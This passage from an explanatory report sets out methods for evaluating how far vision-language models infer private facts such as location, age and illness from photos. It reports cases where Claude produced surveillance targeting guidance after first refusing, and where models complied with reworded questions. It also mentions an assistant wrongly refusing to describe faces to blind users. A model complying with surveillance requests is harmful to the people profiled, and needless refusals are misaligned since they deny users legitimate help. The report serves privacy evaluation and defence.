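| None | 38.7% | 40.7% | 20.6% |
| A written privacy policy | 35.4% | 23.9% | 40.7% |
| The same push towards less detail for every photo | 44.4% | 24.7% | 30.9% |
| A push chosen for each photo | 54.3% | 28.0% | 17.7% |
| Extra training on examples | 60.5% | 12.3% | 27.2% |

The written policy cut excessive disclosure by about two-fifths, mostly by making the model vaguer about everything, including landmarks. An evaluator who counted only excessive detail would rank it above the push chosen for each photo, even though that push was right far more often. It helps to report excessive vagueness as well as excessive detail, because someone hiding from a former partner may reasonably prefer the vaguer model, while a tourist would not.

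Just before the model starts to answer, a simple formula uses the model's internal numbers for the photo and question to predict which of the three levels of detail suits the picture. If it predicts the least or most detailed level, the method shifts these numbers toward that level while the model writes. If it predicts the middle level, the method changes nothing.

Chen and colleagues found that a formula of this kind predicted the right level for 54–59% of photos, while the four models' own answers were right for only 28–47%. The models seem to represent much of the information they need to be discreet but not to use it. A poor discretion score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise a private scene, and its developer may be able to improve the score without teaching the model anything new.

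### Stated wishes and volunteered facts

The right level in this test depends on what the picture shows, not how the user phrases the question, so the test can't show whether a model respects a preference a user has stated. An evaluator could test this with pairs of requests. In one, a woman asks for a caption for a photo taken from her balcony. In the other, she first mentions that her flatmate doesn't want anybody to know where they live. If the captions name the neighbourhood equally often in both versions, the model is ignoring the flatmate's wish.

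A model can also reveal a private fact that nobody asked about. The student who wants advice on arranging a dormitory room might be told that a humidifier would help in a Wisconsin winter. The student already knows where the room is, but the same remark could do harm in a public caption or in a reply to a stranger who uploaded the photo. Location tests can't measure how often this happens, because every question in them is a request for the location. A suitable test would pair photos with ordinary requests, such as describing the room or improving the lighting, and count the replies that contain a private fact. A model could do badly on this test even if it refuses to tell anybody where the student lives.

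Models can also wrongly refuse legitimate requests, as blind testers at Be My Eyes found when an assistant wouldn't describe faces. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score, so an evaluator also needs to test legitimate requests. For photos, these could include a blind user asking what a friend is wearing or a journalist checking a picture of a bombed public building.

### What system cards measure

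OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V discussed ungrounded inference and reported tests of whether the model would identify people in photos. Anthropic's recent cards are organised around the company's usage policy instead. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, has sections on child safety, self-harm, political bias and elections, but no heading covers inferring personal facts from photos.

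Its general tests show how a model and a product built on it can differ. Through the programming interface, with no added instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. On the claude.ai website, where Anthropic's standard instructions apply, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of benign ones. Harmful responses were therefore about 11 times as common through the interface (5.33% against 0.47%), although the underlying model was the same. Even the website tests don't fully reproduce deployed behaviour, because Anthropic ran them without the real-time filters and monitoring it uses in production.

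These totals cover 16 policy areas in seven languages and provide little information about privacy. Most of the model's decline from Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests through the interface came from questions about illegal drugs.

The most relevant test covers tracking and surveillance. A simulated user gradually steers a conversation towards a harmful aim, and graders check whether the model behaves appropriately throughout. Without added instructions, Mythos 5.1 did worse on this test than Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also reports a decline from Opus 5 in this area. Two declines in a month are worth watching, but scores from different cards may not be comparable. The Claude Sonnet 5 card, for example, reports that Anthropic had updated its surveillance tests to keep up with new threats.

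Evaluators also need to record exactly which product they tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Those safeguards are not aimed at privacy, so the two may well respond alike to a photo of a stranger's kitchen, but only a test could confirm that.

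### Filters, bans and people who keep asking

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits non-consensual surveillance and profiling, but the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who did it anyway. One account, which Anthropic linked to a commercial intelligence vendor, gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and had it return the posters' demographic groups, locations and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each finding. This is much the same task as the attribute tests, but on real people.

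Claude's refusals were uneven. It refused to write a report for a Chinese security operation, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In another case it complied across many sessions. With two Iranian units, it refused explicit requests for profiling but complied with many requests to build surveillance software. A test of only openly abusive questions would have missed most of this. We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases, because they include only the misuse that Anthropic detected.

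A developer can also use a classifier, a separate program that checks requests or responses and blocks some of them. When Anthropic introduced its capability tests in September 2026, it mentioned new classifiers to block surveillance and weapons misuse. But its conclusions mention only classifiers for weapons development, and its threat report likewise describes new ones for explosives and weapons. For surveillance, that report describes bans, better detection and plans for new safeguards. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a classifier will catch questions about a stranger's photos.

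Account bans are hard to include in a test because they come after the model has answered. A mass profiler might lose an account after a few thousand requests, but a man looking for his former partner may need only one answer. Evaluators could usefully report how many answers an ordinary account received before the provider intervened, if it did.

### Models that anyone can download

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, so capability is the main thing to measure. Three of the five open models that Tömekçe and colleagues tested were mostly free from safeguards to begin with. One of them, CogAgent-VQA, is a weaker model than GPT-4V but scored more than three times as high on plainly worded questions.

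Refusals by closed models can give only limited protection. Even if every closed model refused perfectly, a determined intruder could still use the open-weight Kimi K3, which placed only seven percentage points fewer of Anthropic's Flickr photos within 1 km of their true location than the best Claude model did. Refusals would still stop many casual users, who won't bother to run a model themselves.

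Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that actors had moved to open-source models after the company's safeguards caused too much friction (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a system that writes dossiers on mobile phone users for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban didn't affect the finished system, which ran on other models on local computers.

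### Changing the photo instead

Nadia can't control which model a stranger uses, but she can alter her photos before she posts them. *GeoShield* (2025) adds small perturbations designed to mislead models, and *GeoCloak* (2026) manipulates peripheral clues. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (September 2026) changes the compressed version of a picture that an image generator works with, which its researchers say leaves fewer visible marks than changing individual pixels.

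Commercial models are closed, so the researchers can't calculate directly which changes to a photo would confuse the models. They tune the changes against GeoCLIP, an open model that links photos to GPS coordinates, and rely on the effect carrying over to other models. They also penalise changes to edges and structure so that the photo looks almost the same to people.

They tested the altered photos on five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The share of photos that the models placed within 1 km of the true location fell below 5%, and the location errors grew to more than 2,500 km. They report that the protection still worked when they transformed the images or tried to clean them. With an optional second step that replaces visible clues with invented ones, the models named the right country for 20% of the photos and the right region for none.

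These are good results, but 5% is still a lot for someone who posts often. Over ten independent photos, that gives a 40% chance of being located at least once. The first step also doesn't protect against people, who can still read the name of the pub in the background.

Some defences aim to make a model refuse to answer, rather than to mislead it. Fan and colleagues tested one by measuring how often models answered questions about the altered photos. Since GPT-4V almost stopped refusing after a change of wording, an evaluator should also test such a defence with reworded questions.

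Altered photos stay online for years, so a defence also has to work on models developed after it. Researchers can measure this by keeping a set of protected photos and testing each new model on them.

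## How would a complete evaluation be run and reported?

In this hypothetical example, an independent laboratory wants to know how much a new VLM reveals about people who post ordinary photos. The numbers are invented unless attributed to a named study. The laboratory recruits 500 adults in a country with 20 million adults. It picks ten photos at random from each volunteer's past posts, removes the coordinates saved with each photo and keeps them as the correct answers.

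Volunteers prove their home area, age and occupation with documents, and a doctor confirms whether each has a long-term illness, which 100 of them do. The evaluation records home area as one of 1,000 districts with about 20,000 adults each, age as a five-year band, and occupation as one of 50 groups.

### Choosing the attacker

The main attacker is a curious stranger who finds an account that lists only its owner's country. Like the motivated intruder, this stranger has no special skills but has half an hour, a web connection and a current model. A separate run covers an attacker who is a former partner and already knows which region the owner moved to.

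Before running any tests, the evaluators write down what counts as a right answer and which results they will publish. If they chose the scoring rule afterwards, they could usually find one that made the model look either safe or alarming.

The evaluators run the model with and without web search, with prompts worded to minimize refusals. For each fact, the model gives an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100, or abstains. The evaluators also ask the public chatbot built on the model the same questions in plain words.

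### What to compare the model with

| Who or what guesses | Home area right | Age right | Occupation right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 4% | 16% | 10% |
| Model, given another person's photos | 2% | 12% | 7% |
| Untrained person, search engine, 30 minutes | 14% | 32% | 28% |
| Expert, three hours | 38% | 44% | 45% |
| Model without search | 22% | 47% | 44% |
| Model with search | 34% | 48% | 46% |
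| Untrained person, search engine and model, 30 minutes | 36% | 49% | 48% |

With the most common answer as the control baseline, the model with search has a gain of 0.31 on home area, 0.38 on age and 0.40 on occupation. A high score when the model is given another person's photos instead of the volunteer's would suggest a leak, such as a file name that contains the volunteer's district.

Comparing a model with people takes more planning than comparing it with guesses. A tester's first judgment of a volunteer would influence a second, so the laboratory assigns volunteers to testers at random and gives each tester ten. It pays a bonus for right answers to encourage the testers to try hard. The expert judges only 100 volunteers, because 500 would take 1,500 hours.

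Testers should also log the time they spend on failures. D'Entremont and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to identify 500 patients from an anonymised clinical study report, which took 170 hours and produced six suspected matches, all of low confidence. Counting only the hours spent on those six would have made the attack look much faster.

### What the model adds to existing tools

An untrained person can already do a reverse image search, which looks for copies or lookalikes of a picture on the web. It works well on landmarks and on photos published elsewhere, but poorly on an ordinary street. The 14% in the table includes whatever such tools can do. The model's uplift, the amount it adds to what people can already do, is therefore 36% minus 14%, or 22 percentage points. Comparing the 36% with the score for the most common answer would overstate the uplift by 10 points, because people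 can already gain those points with a search engine. The evaluators also have to turn off AI-written answers in the search engine so that the testers working without a model don't get help from one.

It makes sense to report a new model's gain over both the 14% baseline and the best model anyone can already download. A developer might consider only the second comparison fair, and it is a reasonable measure of one release's effect. If the downloadable model finds 29% of home areas with search, the new one adds only five points. But if every developer reasons this way, each can release a slightly better model and none ever has to act, although together the releases raise the share of home areas people can find from 14% to 36%.

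A model can also provide uplift by lowering the cost of each right answer. The untrained testers spent 250 hours and correctly identified 70 home areas. At €34.90 an hour, the average EU labour cost that d'Entremont and colleagues used, each right answer cost about €125. If the model costs €2 per person, similar to the $1 to $4 that Lermen and colleagues spent per profile, each right answer would cost about €6. The model would still be much cheaper even if it were no more accurate than the testers.

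With search, the model identified 170 home areas correctly, up from 110 without it. The logs show that in 25 of these cases it found the same photo elsewhere online, and in 15 it read an address in a photo. It inferred the other 130.

### How many people are left

Correctly inferring a person's home area cuts 20 million candidates to 20,000. If the model also gets the person's age band (1 person in 15) and occupation (1 in 50) right, about 27 people fit. Correctly inferring an illness doesn't narrow the group further, because a stranger has no list of who is ill.

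The model got all three facts right for 60 volunteers, or 12%. This is higher than the 7.5% predicted by multiplying the three success rates, because some albums are more revealing than others in every respect. The untrained testers got all three right for 10 volunteers. Reporting "27 candidates" without the 12% would be misleading, because for the other 88% of volunteers, the group usually doesn't include the album's owner.

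### How far a user can trust an answer

The model with search named the correct home area for 170 volunteers and the wrong one for 230. It abstained on 75 and refused to answer for 25. The evaluators used its confidence ratings to see how the results change when a user ignores low-confidence answers.

| Answers the user keeps | Right | Wrong | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 170 | 230 | 34% | 43% |
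| Confidence of 60 or more | 100 | 25 | 20% | 80% |
| Confidence of 90 or more | 50 | 5 | 10% | 91% |

The evaluators had chosen to report precision at 20% recall, so the headline figure is the model's 80%. The untrained testers never reached 20% recall, so the comparison with them has to use a lower recall. At 10% recall, their precision was 63% and the model's was 91%.

Illness needs its own figures, because the model was right for 83% of volunteers and always answering "not ill" would have been right for 80%. The model labelled 75 people as ill, and 45 of them were, so it found 45% of the ill volunteers and 40% of its "ill" labels were wrong. The laboratory could measure this better by recruiting 250 ill volunteers out of 500, but it would then have to recalculate precision, the share of "ill" labels that are right, for a realistic population. The same model's precision would be 86% in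 that sample, but about 24% if only 5% of the people a user looks up are ill.

### How certain the percentages are

Tömekçe and colleagues reported a 95% interval of 74.1% to 81.1% around GPT-4V's 77.6% accuracy on 554 labels. The usual formula for the margin on a share p of n answers is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

which here gives 1.96 × √(0.776 × 0.224 / 554), or about 3.5 percentage points either way. If the researchers repeated the study many times with new labels of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true accuracy. To halve the margin, they would need four times as many labels. They also repeated the test three times with a little randomness in the model's answers and got between 76.2% and 77.8%. This shows that the answers were stable, but not that another set of photos would give the same result.

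The formula assumes that each answer is independent of the others. The 554 labels came from about 280 photos, though, and a blurred photo makes all of its labels harder to infer. Ten photos from one person have the same problem. If Ruth lives beside a famous bridge, a model may place eight of her photos correctly, while Omar's ten pictures of his allotment all fail. A rough correction is

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

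where N is the number of photos, m is the number per person and ρ is how strongly results for the same person's photos are correlated, from 0 to 1.

If the model places 20% of the 5,000 photos within 1 km of where the volunteer took them, the margin of error is 1.1 points when the photos are treated as independent. If photos from the same person are correlated at ρ = 0.3, the sample is equivalent to about 1,350 independent photos and the margin is 2.1 points. At ρ = 1, each person counts once and the margin is 3.5 points.

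Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors, which measure how much a score typically varies by chance, for tests that ask several questions about each passage of text. Correcting for these groups tripled the standard error on one test but changed it by only 10% on another, so evaluators have to calculate the effect from their own data. Miller recommends publishing the number of groups beside the number of questions, which here means "5,000 photos from 500 people".

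The laboratory can resample its volunteers the way Jiang and colleagues resampled their photographers, which requires no estimate of ρ. They drew photographers at random, with repeats allowed, until they had as many as in the original test, and kept all of each one's photos. They then recalculated the score, repeated the whole process 10,000 times, and reported the range that contained the middle 95% of the results.

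When two conditions use the same volunteers, evaluators should compare them person by person. Adding search corrected the model's answer about home area for 80 volunteers and made it wrong for 20 others, a net improvement of 12 points. The margin of error on that improvement would be 5.5 points if evaluators treated the two runs as unrelated samples. Comparing person by person reduces it to 3.8 points because it leaves out the volunteers whom both versions located or both missed.

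Small groups need a different formula for confidence intervals. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual one for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Suppose the model finds the home area of one of the 25 volunteers who live in villages. The usual formula gives an interval from −4% to 12%, even though a success rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, which Giomi and colleagues used in Anonymeter, runs from 0.7% to 19.5%, which is too wide to show much about how often the model can locate villagers.

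Asking each question several times also makes the score less noisy. In Miller's example of yes-or-no questions whose difficulty varies evenly, asking twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test. Miller advises against making the model always give its most likely answer just to reduce noise, since this can change the score itself.

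### From a rate to a risk

The number of people affected depends on the success rate and on how many accounts someone tries. A profiler who runs a million accounts through the model at €2 each, and keeps only answers with a confidence of 60 or more, would spend €2 million and get about 200,000 correct home areas and 50,000 wrong ones. This assumes the accounts resemble the volunteers', but people who join a privacy study may post more than most.

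A former partner targets only one person, but is almost certain to try. The model also does better for him because he can tell it the right region. When evaluators supply the region, the model finds 52% of home areas instead of 34%, while guessing the most common answer within each region is right for 12%. The gain rises from 0.31 to 0.45. Multiplying the average success rate by the number of attempts would make him a negligible part of the total risk, although he may be the most dangerous user.

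The severity of each fact also matters. The point system of Tsaprazlis and colleagues gives illness 30 points and home area 5. The model located 150 more volunteers than guessing the most common area for everyone would have, or 750 points. It found 30 more ill volunteers than random labelling would have, or 900 points.

By this measure illness is the bigger problem. For a woman hiding from a violent man, though, revealing her home area may be far more dangerous than revealing her diabetes. If home area also got 30 points, its total would be 4,500. The ranking therefore depends more on the weights than on the laboratory's measurements, so evaluators should publish the unweighted counts and treat any weighted total as one opinion about harm.

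Lermen and colleagues name activists, abuse survivors and whistleblowers among those who depend on anonymity. Grainge and colleagues warn of stalking, harassment and large-scale surveillance. People at risk may post more carefully than the volunteers, which would lower the success rate, but they face more determined attackers. Evaluators can separately analyze results for volunteers who say they are careful about what they post. Some places may also have higher rates than the average. In the search-log test by d'Entremont and colleagues, the overall rate met the 0.47% threshold, but the rate in one Belgian region, around Mechelen, was 0.671%.

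A study of consenting adults leaves out children, whose photos mostly come from parents, schools and sports clubs. A stranger may be able to work out from the badge on a school jumper where a child will be at half past three every weekday. Evaluators could test whether a model can do the same by using staged photos of invented uniforms and a made-up school website, so that no real child is involved.

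### A table to copy

The right-hand column continues the hypothetical example.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model, version, test date, tools and settings | New VLM, with and without web search, four answers per question |
| Attacker | Stranger who knows the country; separate run for a former partner who knows the region |
| People and photos | 500 consenting adults, 5,000 photos chosen at random from their posts |
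| Source of the right answers | Documents, a doctor's confirmation, phone coordinates |
| Home area: right, wrong, abstained, refused | 170, 230, 75, 25 |
| How the model got the right answers | 15 read, 25 looked up, 130 inferred |
| Control baseline and gain | 4%; gain of 0.31 |
| Untrained person with a search engine | 14% |
| Expert, on 100 people | 38% (interval 29–48%) |
| Uplift for an untrained person | 22 points (16–28) |
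| Uplift over the best downloadable model | 5 points |
| Candidates left when home area, age and occupation are right | About 27, for 12% of people |
| Precision at 20% recall | 80% (73–87%) |
| Illness: ill people found; "ill" labels that were right | 45 of 100; 45 of 75 |
| Public chatbot, plain question | 9% of home areas right, 62% refused |
| Public chatbot, reworded and repeated questions | 30% right |
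| Cost per right home area | €6, against €125 for an untrained person |
| Result for the most exposed attacker and group | Former partner: 52%; villagers: too few to say |
| How the intervals were calculated | By resampling people, not photos |

### When should a developer act?

There seems to be no agreed threshold for how much a model may infer about private people. Even for released datasets, d'Entremont and colleagues found the European Data Protection Board unclear on whether every case needs a formal limit, so they derived their own. They started from 5%, the strictest limit they found in standards for sensitive data that is not public. They lowered this to about 1% because intruders' background facts contain errors and earlier studies could confirm only 23% of suspected matches.

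They then assumed a 30% chance that a recipient deliberately attacks the data and a 12.6% chance of a breach. Under those assumptions, an attack can succeed for at most 2.35% of people without exceeding the 1% limit. Divided among five teams of attackers, that is 0.47% each. If the chance of a deliberate attack were 50%, each team's threshold would fall to 0.32%.

This derivation shows which judgements a threshold requires, but its result doesn't carry over to a VLM. It relies on controls over recipients, and it starts from a limit on identifying people, while most of the laboratory's questions don't involve naming anyone.

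A developer can still commit to a rule before the test. For instance, it could promise to act if the lower end of the interval for uplift on home area is above ten points and precision at 20% recall is at least 75%. In the example, the figures are 16 points and 80%, so the developer would have to act. Both thresholds are judgements about how much harm is acceptable, and people who have been stalked should probably help to set them.

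The developer could make the chatbot name only a country or region when a picture shows somebody's home and then run the plain and reworded questions again. The fall from 34% for the model to 30% for the chatbot with reworded questions suggests that the existing refusals protect people mostly from casual users. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, it has to act before release, because it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.
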